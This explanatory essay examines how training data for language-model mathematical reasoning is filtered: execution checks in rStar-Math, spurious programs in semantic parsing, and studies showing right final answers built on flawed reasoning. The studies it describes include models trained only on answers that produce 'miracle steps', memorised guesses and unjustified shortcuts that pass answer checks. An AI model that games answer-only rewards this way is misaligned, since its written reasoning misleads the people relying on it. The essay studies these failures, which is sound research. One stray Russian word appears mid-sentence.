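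In an extreme case from the paper's appendix, the task is to prove that if pt + a is a perfect square for some t, then a^((p−1)/2) − 1 is divisible by the prime p. Python executes only an import, a definition of three symbols, and a final `print` of the conclusion that the expression is divisible by p. The whole argument is in comments, so the program would have run equally well with any other argument.

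Guan and colleagues present this as a correct proof, but the statement is false as written. If p = 3, a = 3 and t = 2, then pt + a = 9 is a perfect square, but a^((p−1)/2) − 1 = 2 is not divisible by 3. The argument relies on Fermat's little theorem, by which k^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p if p does not divide k. An early comment includes this condition, but the later ones don't account for it.

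In another example, the task is to find the smallest positive a for which all roots of x³ + ax² + ax + 1 = 0 are real. The model derives the answer in comments and ends with `print(3)`. The answer is right, but running the code did not check it, since `print(4)` would also have run. The derivation also has a small gap, because it applies the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which requires non-negative numbers, to products of pairs of roots without showing that these products are positive. They are positive because a polynomial with only positive coefficients has no positive roots, so all three roots are negative. The preference model gave the step a score of 0.9999.

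A step can also lead in the wrong direction even though its code runs. Guan and colleagues show a solution in which the model spends three steps setting up an equation with SymPy, a Python library for algebra. All three steps pass the execution filter, but continuing from them would have produced a wrong answer. In the fourth step, the model switches to a simpler approach and solves the problem. Guan and colleagues present this as an example of self-reflection, which they had not trained the model to do.

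Another example of self-correction shows how little the interpreter may contribute. Three corners of a parallelogram are (5, 3), (6, 8) and (7, 4), and the fourth must have an x-coordinate greater than 7. The model first computes the corner (6, −1). It then notes in a comment that 6 is not greater than 7, switches to another formula, and gets (8, 9), whose coordinates sum to the correct answer, 17. The program had printed nothing by that point, so the model must have worked out the 6 itself. If the model had written `assert x > 7`, which stops the program unless the condition holds, Python would have rejected the first corner. Without that check, the faulty step ran and stayed in the solution. Such a trajectory does not consist only of correct steps, though a model may learn something useful from seeing a mistake and its repair.

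### What the step values add

After execution, the step values help filter out some of the remaining errors. Candidate B in the coin example ran without an error, but its misreading led to the wrong answer and its value fell to −1. It could enter the fine-tuning data only if a later mistake cancelled the misreading. Errors that usually spoil the final answer should be rare in the data, because Guan and colleagues kept only trajectories with right answers and preferred those whose steps often led to right answers.

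The values don't help detect errors that leave the final answer correct. Suppose the model had also offered the spurious program that returns 1/2 because the coin is fair. Every rollout uses the same 5 tosses, so the program would always give the correct answer and its value would stay at 1. A's value can never return to 1 after the failure in the third rollout. The spurious solution could therefore outrank the sound one when the developers choose trajectories by average step value. False text above correct code can earn a high value in the same way.

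The values are also rough. With 16 rollouts and up to eight candidates at each step, many steps get only one or two visits, and in the first two rounds a single visit gives a value of either 1 or −1.

### Wrong reference answers

All of these values depend on the reference answers being right. After four rounds, about 73,000 problems, just under 10% of the total, remained unsolved, and many of them were synthetic. Guan and colleagues inspected a random sample of 20 and found that 19 had wrong reference answers. They concluded that the remaining problems were low quality and stopped training.

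For these problems, answer match would wrongly reject a sound solution, giving it −1 for disagreeing with a wrong reference answer. This does limited harm to the training data, because a problem with no accepted solutions contributes nothing to either model. The search also turned out to be useful for detecting bad problems. But the sample was small and included only problems the search had failed to solve, so it does not give an error rate for the whole collection.

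A wrong reference answer does more damage when some trajectory reaches it, because wrong reasoning is then scored +1. This probably happened in some cases, since GPT-4 supplied the reference answers to the synthetic problems, with as few as three of its ten solutions agreeing. rStar-Math removed synthetic problems for which fewer than half of the trajectories matched the reference answer. This probably removed many wrong answers, along with some hard problems whose answers were right.

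### Later scores and related filters

The 7-billion-parameter version of rStar-Math scored 90.0% on MATH and 53.3% on AIME 2024 when it searched over 64 trajectories, compared with 85.5% and 44.6% for OpenAI's o1-preview. These results were striking for such a small model in January 2025, but they are now mainly of historical interest. By September 2025, *Attention as a Compass* (2025) reported 90.0% on a 500-problem subset of MATH for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In December, *AgentMath* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reported 90.6% on AIME 2024 for a 30-billion-parameter model that uses Python. The Microsoft group moved on to reinforcement learning with rStar2-Agent.

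Other studies only partly substitute for the missing experiment, which would run rStar-Math's search without its execution filter. The closest in subject, *MuMath-Code* (2024), predates rStar-Math. It describes training data for mathematics with Python in which some solutions included failed code and the debugging that followed. Keeping only the final code that ran lowered the accuracy of the trained models. Failed attempts can therefore be worth keeping if the solution goes on to repair them. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) also found that 39.4% of correct responses included code that failed to run.

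*Terminal-Universe* (2026) directly compares training with and without a filter, but on tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a terminal. The filter was a verifier for each task, which is a stricter test than checking that code runs without errors. Training on the 25,400 trajectories that passed gave a score of 56.4, and training on all 35,100 gave 56.0. On data from harder tasks, the 3,500 trajectories that passed gave 55.4, and all 7,100 gave 53.2. The reported uncertainties are two to three points or slightly more, so neither difference is firmly established, but the smaller set did at least as well in both cases.

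Filters can also be too strict. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) examines training data for models that write software. Such data usually includes only programs that pass every test. Relaxing that rule moderately, or adding a language model's judgement, raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points, because the strict rule had discarded useful solutions. But relaxing the rule made results worse when the sets of tests were small and weak. Checking only that code runs without errors is weaker than any such set of tests, so this finding does not directly apply to rStar-Math.

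Some newer systems are less strict about failed code. Cao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, discard a trajectory for execution failures only if its answer is wrong and all its tool calls failed. They tested this rule together with a second filter, so its separate effect is unknown. When a block of code fails, Luo and colleagues ask the model to replace it, and if the replacements also fail, they return to the original written calculation. They also turn some of the failed programs into debugging examples.

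Several of these designs also separate running the code from judging the reasoning. *SCI-PRM* (2026), which covers scientific problems, runs the code first, then labels each step by whether continuations from it reach the reference answer. A language model also judges how the step used its tools. *ReMCTS* (2026) applies tree search with execution feedback to programming and describes its automatic acceptance of a program as "a risk-controlled stopping rule, not a correctness oracle". Luo and colleagues go furthest towards checking the text. They run the code in a solution, then have a separate language model judge whether the real output is consistent with the surrounding reasoning. They remove solutions that fail or convert them back to plain text.

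## Right answers from wrong programs

Once a program has run, the next filter is usually answer match. It judges each solution only as a whole and accepts any that reaches the right answer, including spurious programs such as the one that returned 1/2 because the coin was fair. Researchers in semantic parsing met this problem years before language models solved problems in Python. Semantic parsing translates a question or instruction in ordinary language into a program to run on a table, a database or a simple simulated scene.

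Early semantic parsers learned from sentences paired with programs that experts had written. Experts are expensive, so researchers turned to sentences paired with only the right answer. The training algorithm searched for programs that produced that answer and treated whatever it found as a correct translation. This is much like rejection sampling with answer match, except that the programs are in a small specialised language instead of Python.

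### Learning programs from answers alone

Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017), in *From Language to Programs*, worked with SCONE, a dataset of instructions for changing small scenes. One instruction tells the man in the yellow hat to move to the left of the woman in blue. Two of the programs that carry it out are:

```
move(hasHat(yellow), leftOf(hasShirt(blue)))    # correct
move(hasShirt(red), 1)                          # spurious
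```

The man in the yellow hat also wears a red shirt, and the place to the left of the woman is position 1. Both programs therefore produce the right scene, but only the first follows the instruction.

Such accidents are common because the language has several ways to pick out each person and place. A SCONE example has five consecutive instructions, and training uses only the starting and final scenes. If each step had four versions that happened to have the same effect, 4⁵ = 1,024 programs would reach the right final scene, though perhaps only one would follow the wording throughout. Guu and colleagues found at least 1,600 matching programs per example on average, almost all of them spurious. They expected the problem to be worse in a general-purpose language such as Python.

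A model trained on the spurious program learns that "man in the yellow hat" means "person in the red shirt", and will move the wrong person when the clothes change. Training can also entrench the mistake. If a program earns a reward of 1 for the right result and 0 otherwise, reinforcement learning changes the model in the direction

Σ p(z|x) R(z) ∇ log p(z|x)

where x is the instruction, z a program, p(z|x) the model's current probability of writing that program, and R(z) the reward. The last factor is the change that would make z more likely. Each successful program thus gets a weight equal to its current probability. If a spurious program is 100 times as likely as the correct one, it gets about 99% of the weight, and its lead can grow with every update.

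An untrained model is more likely to produce a short program by chance than a long one. In the notation that Guu and colleagues used, the correct program above has six symbols and the spurious one has four. If the model chose each symbol at random from ten options, it would write the spurious program 100 times as often as the correct one.

To counter this, they added randomness to the search and spread the weight more evenly over all programs that gave the right result. This keeps the correct program among the candidates until other examples favour it, though it does not identify which program is correct. The method beat the previous best results in all three parts of SCONE. Rejection sampling from a language model has the same bias, since if the model usually reaches the right answer by a spurious route, most of the accepted solutions will be spurious.

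### Changing the table

Questions about tables leave even more room for a wrong program to reach the right answer by accident. In *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables* (2015), Pasupat and Liang noticed that the number of nonsensical programs that reached the right answer grew as programs were allowed to combine more operations. In *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations* (2016), they listed every program up to a certain size that answered a question correctly, and found an average of about 25,000 per question.

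One of their questions asks where the last first-place finish occurred. The table lists an athlete's results, with first places in Finland in 2003 and Thailand in 2007, so the answer is Thailand. One spurious program picks the first place with the longest time. It gets the right answer because the 2007 relay took 182 seconds, while the 400 metres in 2003 took 47. Another takes the year in the last row, 2008, subtracts 1 and looks up the venue for 2007.

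To separate the programs, Pasupat and Liang shuffled or resampled the cells within each column to make 30 fictitious tables per question. In one of them the last first place was in China and the slowest in Germany, so the correct program and the first spurious one gave different answers. This is the changed-input check. Asking people for the right answers to all 30 tables would have cost too much, so Pasupat and Liang chose the five that would best divide the candidates. They put programs that agreed on all 30 tables into one group, and then minimised

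(1/|Q|) Σ |F| log |F|

where |Q| is the number of groups and each F is a set of groups that the five chosen tables cannot tell apart. The sum is small when the five tables leave many small sets.

The method removed 98.3% of spurious programs when the answers for the five tables were perfect, and 92.1% when the answers came from crowd workers. The второй figure leaves out the questions on which the method failed. In 11.3% of cases the workers' answers eliminated every candidate, and in 9% they eliminated the correct group. Some workers made mistakes or read the question differently, and some fictitious tables made no sense, for example by giving a person a date of death before the date of birth. When one disagreement was allowed, the answers eliminated every candidate in only 3% of cases, but the method removed only 78% of spurious programs.

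In a rough calculation, the filter raises precision from 12% to about 63%. If 3,000 of the 25,000 candidates are correct, which is about the average that Pasupat and Liang found, removing 92.1% of the other 22,000 leaves about 1,700 spurious programs. The numbers vary widely between questions, but even a filter this strong can leave many spurious programs.

### Related examples and voting

Yes-or-no answers make accidental matches even more likely. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues, 2017) uses a dataset in which each sentence is true or false of an image, so a program that answers at random is right half the time. The dataset pairs each sentence with four images, and requiring the right answer on all four cuts the chance of an accidental match from 1/2 to 1/16.

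That was not enough to make training work. If the search tries 1,600 wrong programs that answer at random, about 100 will still pass. Many wrong programs also do better than chance because they are nearly right. For example, "at least two" and "exactly two" give different answers only when an image contains three or more of the objects.

Goldman and colleagues therefore pooled evidence from different sentences. They replaced words such as "yellow", "square" and "3" with placeholders for a colour, a shape and a number, so that many sentences took the same abstract form. A program pattern that succeeded across all of these was less likely to be spurious. They also wrote programs by hand for 106 abstract sentences and generated training examples from them. Accuracy rose to 82.5%, 14.7 points above the previous best.

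Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021), in *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, used the same dataset and rewarded the model for translating a phrase the same way wherever it occurred. If two sentences both mention a yellow object above a black object, their programs should share the parts that express this. Most of the improvement came from changing the programming language, which had special functions that forced the same phrase into different code in different sentences. Replacing those functions raised the share of development sentences answered correctly on all four images from 64.8% to 73.6%, and adding the consistency reward raised it to 75.9%.

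Lee, Kim and Jung (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, filtered programs without needing new answers. They collected the programs that were right on a sentence's own images and ran them on about 80 images from other examples. They presumed that the most common result for each image was right, and dropped programs that disagreed with the majority too often. The filter raised the share of test sentences answered correctly on all four images from 74.0% to 75.2% when applied to an improved version of the parser with Gupta and colleagues' redesigned language.

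The majority can be wrong. For the sentence "There are 2 black blocks", the vote gave equally high scores to a program that checked for at least two black blocks and one that checked only whether any box contained an object. The correct program, which checked for exactly two, agreed with the majority on only 62% of the images and fell below the threshold.

### The same filter in mathematical datasets

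Datasets that mix text and Python, such as those behind ToRA and Nemotron-Math, similarly rely on answer matching. ToRA also rejects solutions with tool errors, but a wrong program that runs without errors and produces the right answer still passes.

MARIO involved more human work, but the reviewers mostly looked at answers. GPT-4 made four attempts at each MATH training problem and solved 66.7% of them under an initial strict comparison of answers. Liao and colleagues then looked for correct answers it had missed. Some solutions had a whole sentence in the answer field, and others gave an equivalent expression, such as 4/3 − 7x/6 instead of (8 − 7x)/6. These corrections raised coverage to 83.9% and supplied about 31% of the MATH solutions collected up to that point. Adding the reviewed data raised the trained model's accuracy on MATH from 40.2% to 43.5%.

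The review therefore dealt mainly with false rejects, and Liao and colleagues describe no comparable check for false accepts. They then trained a 34-billion-parameter model on the data collected so far and sampled up to 100 solutions for each problem still unsolved, stopping after four right answers. This brought the number of MATH problems with a solution to 7,011 out of 7,500.

Answer match is least reliable on hard problems like these. Suppose a model solves an easy problem soundly in 60% of attempts and reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning in 1%. About 98% of the accepted solutions will be sound. On a hard problem where both rates are 1%, only half will be. Sampling more solutions doesn't change these proportions, so a dataset can cover more hard problems while the quality of its reasoning falls.

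### How often the reasoning is wrong

Evaluations of language models on mathematics mostly ignore this kind of error. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Google's Minerva model, counted a solution as correct if its final answer matched, "independent of the quality of the chain-of-thought preceding it". Uesato and colleagues measured trace error rates of 11% to 20% on grade-school problems that same year, and studies from 2025 found much higher rates on harder problems.

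For *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students with competition experience judged solutions by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained with rewards for right answers. The students counted reasoning as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps. The counts here are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Source of the problems | Right answers | Sound reasoning | Flawed reasoning |
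|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 52 | 28 | 24 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| OpenMathReasoning | 52 | 30 | 22 |
| Total | 117 | 58 | 59 |

Developers use OpenMathReasoning, a collection from NVIDIA, for fine-tuning, so its row is the most relevant to training data. Guo and colleagues write that 57.7% of the sampled solutions contain flaws, but in their table 57.7% is the share of right answers with sound reasoning, which makes the flawed share 42.3%. The sample is small, and the problems came from the high-school olympiad part of the collection.

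Logical fallacies made up 59.8% of the main errors in flawed solutions, and guesses another 34.1%. Calculation errors, circular arguments and mishandled inequalities together made up the remaining 6% or so. Python would prevent many of the calculation errors, but that would remove only a small part of the flawed reasoning on these problems.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, give examples of very different flaws. Llama-3.1-70B answered a competition problem by writing seven headings that described what it would calculate, then gave the right answer, 245, without calculating anything. Another model needed the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 and wrote 3.31758 instead of 3.84732, but the whole-number part is 3 either way. A third solution misread the definition of a very large power and still found the right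 last digit, because the misread version ends in the same digit. An interpreter would have corrected only the second error.

Wang and colleagues also found that flawed reasoning among right answers was more common on harder problems. Sampling more solutions and choosing the best with a reward model did not eliminate such cases. Their human judges ignored small errors that did not affect the answer, so their standard was looser than Guo and colleagues'.

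In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) categorized the flaws of a 4-billion-parameter model they had trained only on whether its final answers were right.

| Type of flaw | What happens | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | The model divides by x without checking that x is not 0, and it happens not to be | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | It cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
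| Overgeneralisation | It tests a few cases and declares a rule, which happens to be true | 21 |
| Miracle step | After confused or invalid steps, the right expression appears without a derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | It assumes that the largest triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | It finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

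Mang and colleagues investigated the miracle steps by making the model answer without any reasoning and looking at its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. Random guessing would do far worse, since many of the problems came from AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. Memorised answers are probably part of the explanation, though the experiment doesn't prove it. In interleaved reasoning, a remembered answer could just as easily appear in a `print` statement.

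Larger models also reached right answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues tested them on 32 questions for which every right answer from their small model had rested on flawed reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because the questions were selected to provoke the problem, these rates are a poor guide to ordinary questions. Developers have also released stronger models since then.

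The solutions in these studies were written without Python, and the studies define a flaw differently, so their results don't give a rate for interleaved reasoning. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that nearly all right answers to hard problems come from sound reasoning.

### Which remedies carry over

In semantic parsing, the question and the table are separate, so a researcher can change the table and ask the same question again. In a mathematical problem, the numbers are usually part of the text, and changing them may leave a problem with no sensible answer, like the one about a negative number of cups. That problem came from GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with altered numbers, in which Liao and colleagues also found stored solutions that had not been updated to match. Numbers in competition problems are harder to change because problem writers often choose them so that a particular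 argument works, and a proof problem may have none.

Even when the numbers in a problem can be changed, the check exposes only some of the flaws that Mang and colleagues list. Cancelling the 6s gives the wrong result for 26/64, and a remembered answer will probably be wrong for a new version of the problem. But a rule guessed from three cases passes every test if the rule is true, and a sign error never affects the answer if the question asks for an absolute value.

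Running a program on changed inputs can show that it computes the wrong thing, but not that the text fails to justify a correct method. One problem in Wang and colleagues' study asks for the largest possible |a| + |b| + |c| if |ax² + bx + c| ≤ 1 for all x from 0 to 1. The model assumed that the polynomial takes the values 1, −1 and 1 at x = 0, 1/2 and 1, which gives 8x² − 8x + 1 and the right answer, 17. It then confirmed that this polynomial stays within the limits, but never showed that no other polynomial gives a larger sum. The same assumption gives the right answer for every limit, such as 34 when the limit is 2, so changing the limit would not reveal the missing proof.

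Requiring several right answers at once, as Goldman and colleagues did, has limited benefit. They did this to make lucky guesses rare, but a random guess at a single AIME answer has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, compared with 1 in 16 for four yes-or-no answers. Flawed solutions still pass because most of them use a nearly correct method or an answer the model memorized in training, rather than a random guess.

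Consistency across related problems is harder to apply in Python. Gupta and colleagues could redesign their language so that one phrase always corresponded to one piece of code. But Python offers many correct ways to write the same calculation, so two sound programs for similar problems may share little code.

Voting on execution results carries over best. If each solution contains a function with its inputs on a separate line, as in Caco, a developer can run all the accepted functions on new inputs and look for outputs that differ, without knowing the correct answers. Voting on the original problem would be pointless, because every accepted solution already gives the same answer. The weakness that Lee and colleagues found remains: a mistake shared by most of the samples wins the vote. The functions also have to contain the whole method, because new inputs can't test work that the model did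 in text if only its result appears in the code.

All four remedies compare programs or their results, so false text beside a correct program passes them all.

### Whether flawed solutions are still worth training on

One could reply that flawed solutions do little harm. A long solution with one irrelevant slip contains many good steps, and discarding it may leave a hard problem with no solution. If the goal is right answers, a model might learn enough from these solutions.

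Lee and colleagues got their best test results with a lenient threshold that left 60% of the spurious programs in the training data. A strict threshold caught 82% of them in a hand-labelled sample, but the model trained on the filtered data did worse, probably because the strict filter also removed correct programs early in training, when the model had found few of them. The result is an argument against rejecting correct programs and doesn't show that the spurious ones were useful.

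Uesato and colleagues made a more direct comparison. The model trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer had a higher trace error but nearly the same final-answer error. Training on imperfect reasoning may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly on problems similar to those in training, while still making the reasoning less trustworthy.

Mang and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. They trained two copies of a small model by reinforcement learning on the same 9,000 problems. They rewarded one copy for right answers. For the other, a learned verifier compared the reasoning with a list of criteria for that problem and scored the whole solution from 0 to 10, and this score was the reward. They then sampled 1,024 solutions to each AIME 2024 problem. The first copy produced at least one right answer for 57.9% of the problems and the second for 83.9%. These figures fell to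 26.7% and 62.6% when the reasoning also had to be sound.

Rewarding sound reasoning therefore improved the answers too. But the second copy had help that the first did not, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, wrote the criteria and supplied the scores for training the verifier. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of flawed data. Gemini also judged whether the reasoning was sound, although its judgments agreed well with those of human experts, and the scores for right answers did not depend on those judgments.

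Miracle steps also fell from 175 to 50, while irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the rise to longer, more detailed solutions, which give the model more chances to make small mistakes. This seems like an improvement, since a reader can learn more from a complete argument with a small, correctable mistake than from an answer with no argument.

The reply is most convincing for small errors in otherwise complete solutions, especially when discarding the solution would remove the problem from the training data. It is weakest for guesses and remembered answers, because training on them rewards the model for skipping the reasoning it should learn. Wang and colleagues argue that such solutions teach answers instead of methods, but they did not test this by training a model. A direct test would fine-tune two copies of a model on the same problems, with the same number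 of correctly answered solutions, and vary only whether the reasoning was sound.

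## Errors a run catches and errors it misses

Running the code helps with only some kinds of error in a solution. Researchers classify these errors in different ways. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026), for instance, puts arithmetic and algebra errors in one category and counts missing cases and circular arguments as reasoning errors. The eight types in this table cover most of the errors that studies of reasoning in text and Python describe.

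| Type of error | Example | What running the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | The model works out 17 × 24 as 398 | Python returns 408, if the model leaves the multiplication to it |
| Algebra | It expands (x − 3)² as x² − 9 | SymPy expands it correctly, if the model asks it to |
| Coding slip | It misspells a function name, or cuts a fraction down to a whole number | Python raises an exception for the misspelling but not for the lost fraction |
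| Misread problem | It finds the area when the question asks for the perimeter | The code runs normally |
| Wrong model | It treats cards drawn without replacement as independent | The code runs normally |
| Missing cases | It searches only positive numbers when one solution is negative | The code runs normally |
| Unjustified generalisation | It tests a few values of n and claims the result for all n | The code runs normally |
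| Text that contradicts the code | It reports a different number from the one Python printed | The code runs normally |

Python mainly prevents arithmetic errors rather than catching them. A model that uses the interpreter to compute 17 × 24 cannot get the product wrong, but the interpreter does not check multiplication the model does in the text. Coding mistakes are the only errors that regularly make a run fail, and some of them don't.

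### Calculation

Models that run code usually score higher than models that reason only in text. This may be because writing a program organises the reasoning better, or because Python calculates more reliably. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated these two explanations with 40 tasks such as arithmetic, sorting and finding shortest paths. Six models solved the tasks in text. They also wrote programs and worked out the output without running them. Python then ran the same programs.

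| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in text | 17.21% |
| Writing a program and simulating it | 17.37% |
| Writing a program and running it in Python | 48.84% |

Running the code scored 31.6 points higher than reasoning in text. Having the model simulate the code gained only 0.15 points over text reasoning (95% confidence interval −0.30 to 0.61), so writing the solution as code made no detectable difference by itself. In 33.08% of all cases, the program was right but the model's simulation of it was wrong. When the program was correct, the models still got its output wrong about two times in three. In only 1.61% of all cases, the simulation was right but the program failed when run.

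These tasks suit Python well because a standard algorithm solves most of them. The six models were also fairly weak. On a smaller set of problems, GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% in text, 41.4% by simulation and 54.0% with Python. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.7%, 73.4% and 77.5%, but these scores cover 330, 158 and 138 problems, so they are hard to compare. For both models, running code beat simulation by less than in the main experiment, where the gap was 31.5 points.

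In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) asked four models to predict the output of 427 short programs, a different task from solving mathematical problems. About half of the failures on valid inputs were computation errors. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash worked out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 instead of 8.

The researchers took 439 of these failures and wrote a line of Python for each calculation that had gone wrong. They ran the code and gave the model the result and the part of its reasoning that was still correct. This repaired about 59% of the failures, leaving 181. People had found the errors and written the code, so a model working alone would probably repair fewer. Some failures remained because the model misused the correct result, and others because it also misjudged a loop or made a new mistake.

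A calculator helps less when the difficulty lies in choosing what to calculate. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, tested models on Countdown, a game that involves combining three or four given numbers to reach a target. A calculator can confirm that 6 × 7 + 2 is 44, but the model has to find that combination itself. A fine-tuned model solved 26.4% of the problems at the first attempt, and a version trained to call a calculator solved 35.8%. Part of this gain may come from the training examples, in which Xu and Wang had also corrected the faulty steps. Calculation errors were common with both three and four numbers, but planning errors were much more common with four than with three.

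Whether a run catches an algebra error depends largely on how much of the algebra the model hands to Python. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues trained models to use Python. One problem asked for the largest real part of (75 + 117i)z + (96 + 144i)/z when |z| = 4. The model substituted z = 4(cos θ + i sin θ) and simplified the real part in text to 324 cos θ − 432 sin θ. It then wrote a program that computed √(324² + 432²) and printed the correct answer, 540.

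The program also defined the expression 324 cos θ − 432 sin θ but never used it. SymPy could have done the whole simplification, but Python only took the square root. If the model had made a sign error in the algebra and arrived at different coefficients, the program would still have run without an error and printed the wrong maximum.

### Coding slips

Syntax errors, exceptions and timeouts account for a minority of program failures. Among the failed programs that Tong and colleagues classified, 9.3% had syntax errors, 11.6% raised an error while running and 8.7% ran out of time. The other 70.4% finished and returned a wrong answer. If these shares hold for all the failures, discarding every program that did not finish would raise the share of correct programs from 49% to only about 58%.

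The types of failure varied by model. Timeouts made up 32% of failures for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2% for Mixtral, while errors during the run made up 2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 32% for Mixtral. Filtering out failed runs therefore removes different kinds of failures depending on which model wrote the code.

Some bugs produce no error message. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) lists the errors in its generated code. In one program, a wrong bound corrupted a sequence from about the 104th term on but left all the earlier terms correct. In another, floating-point division corrupted every entry of a matrix, so the problem appeared to have no solution. A third program turned fractions into whole numbers, so a correct formula with half-integer coefficients failed a comparison with its own data. Such bugs can make a check reject correct results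 as well as accept wrong ones. The researchers found every error on the list by comparing results with values they knew independently, and none by reading the code.

A crash can also reveal little about the reasoning. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a model whose score fell by 10.7 points when it had to answer only in code. The test required default values for the inputs of the model's functions, and the model kept leaving them out. This omission caused all 85 of its type errors. The study attributes the lower score to the omission and not to a change in the model's scientific ability.

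### Misread problems, wrong models and missing cases

The interpreter does not catch a misread problem, which is an error about what the question asks, or a wrong model, which represents the right question with the wrong equations or assumptions. The boundary between the two is not always clear.

Models often misread problems. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) classified errors in mathematical solutions and counted 230 in logic, 185 in understanding the problem and 32 in mathematical concepts. Of the 185 errors in understanding, 69 came from misreading a figure or table, 53 from ignoring a stated condition, 31 from adding a condition and 27 from misinterpreting one. Some problems appear in more than one category.

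A program that starts from a misunderstanding can run and still return a wrong result. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026), models wrote programs to retrieve figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, under four conditions. In one condition, 46 of the 71 programs that ran returned a wrong result. In 39 of those cases, the program retrieved the wrong figures because it filtered the data wrongly. In the best condition, 18 of 87 were wrong, mostly because the result had the wrong unit or shape.

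Letting models repair their code helped, but it also hid some errors. In one condition, 20 programs failed at first and all 20 ran after a repair. Fourteen then gave exactly the right result, but the other six gave a wrong answer with no error message.

The clearest evidence on wrongly formulated problems comes from optimisation. In *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a language model rewrites problems with uncertain data as ordinary optimisation problems, and a second step turns these into code. Without the paper's added memory, the model got 8 of 64 formulations wrong, and the coding step repaired none of them. The coding step introduced only one error into the 56 correct formulations.

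Five of the eight wrong formulations led to a wrong optimal value. The code for the other three ran and gave the reference value, so comparing answers would not have caught the errors in their mathematics.

Missing cases are harder to count because studies usually group them with other reasoning errors. The neglected preconditions that Mang and colleagues found are one form, and code can hide a similar gap in the range of a loop. Suppose a problem asks for the sum of all integers x with x² = x + 6, and the model writes:

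```python
print(sum(x for x in range(1, 1000) if x*x == x + 6))
```

The program prints 3, but −2 is also a solution, so the correct sum is 1. Answer match catches this error. If the problem had asked for the largest solution, the same search would have found the right answer, and answer match would not have caught the missing negative numbers.

Despite these errors, a clean run can be a good sign when a capable model works on a fairly standard task. In *CausalVerify* (2026), seven models wrote programs to estimate causal effects from data, and 66 of the 426 programs that ran (15.5%) were wrong. For the strongest models, at least 93% of the programs that ran were right, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4o.

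### How weakly a clean run predicts a right answer

Bai and colleagues tested mathematical reasoning that interleaves text and code. They sampled 16 responses to each of 60 problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, using a model they had trained by reinforcement learning. All the code ran without an error in 60.6% of the 345 correct responses (about 209) and in 36.0% of the 615 incorrect ones (about 221).

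| | Correct answer | Incorrect answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code ran | 209 | 221 | 430 |
| Some code failed | 136 | 394 | 530 |
| Total | 345 | 615 | 960 |

If a developer kept only the responses in which all the code ran, the share with correct answers would rise from 36% (345/960) to 49% (209/430), so just over half of the remaining responses would still be wrong. The filter would also discard 136 of the 345 correct responses, or 39%. These figures measure only whether the answers are correct. The share with sound reasoning would be lower if some correct answers came from faulty arguments.

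A more lenient rule, which keeps a response if its last piece of code ran, does almost as well. That code ran in 65.5% of correct responses and 40.2% of incorrect ones. The rule has a precision of about 48% and discards 34% of correct responses. Failures earlier in a response therefore add little information about whether it is correct.

Incorrect responses may have had failed code more often partly because they contained more code, with an average of 2.11 pieces compared with 1.47 in correct responses. If failures were independent and each piece were as reliable as those in correct responses, all the code would run in roughly 49% of incorrect responses. The actual figure was 36%, so the amount of code could explain about half of the gap between correct and incorrect responses. Difficulty may also matter, since hard problems tend to require more complicated programs.

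Bai and colleagues' table shows that all the code ran in 36.0% of incorrect responses. They write that these responses "stem specifically from" code that runs but is logically flawed and misleads the model. The table doesn't establish that cause, because in some of these responses the model may have misread the problem before writing any code, or misused a correct output afterwards. To test the claim, one could correct or remove the code's output and see whether the final answer changes.

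The same caution applies to the suggestion that error messages help. Only about 5% of correct responses had an earlier piece of code fail and the last one run. In 34.5% of correct responses, the last piece of code failed, so the answer must have come from the text or an earlier run. This suggests that the model often did not need its last program to answer correctly.

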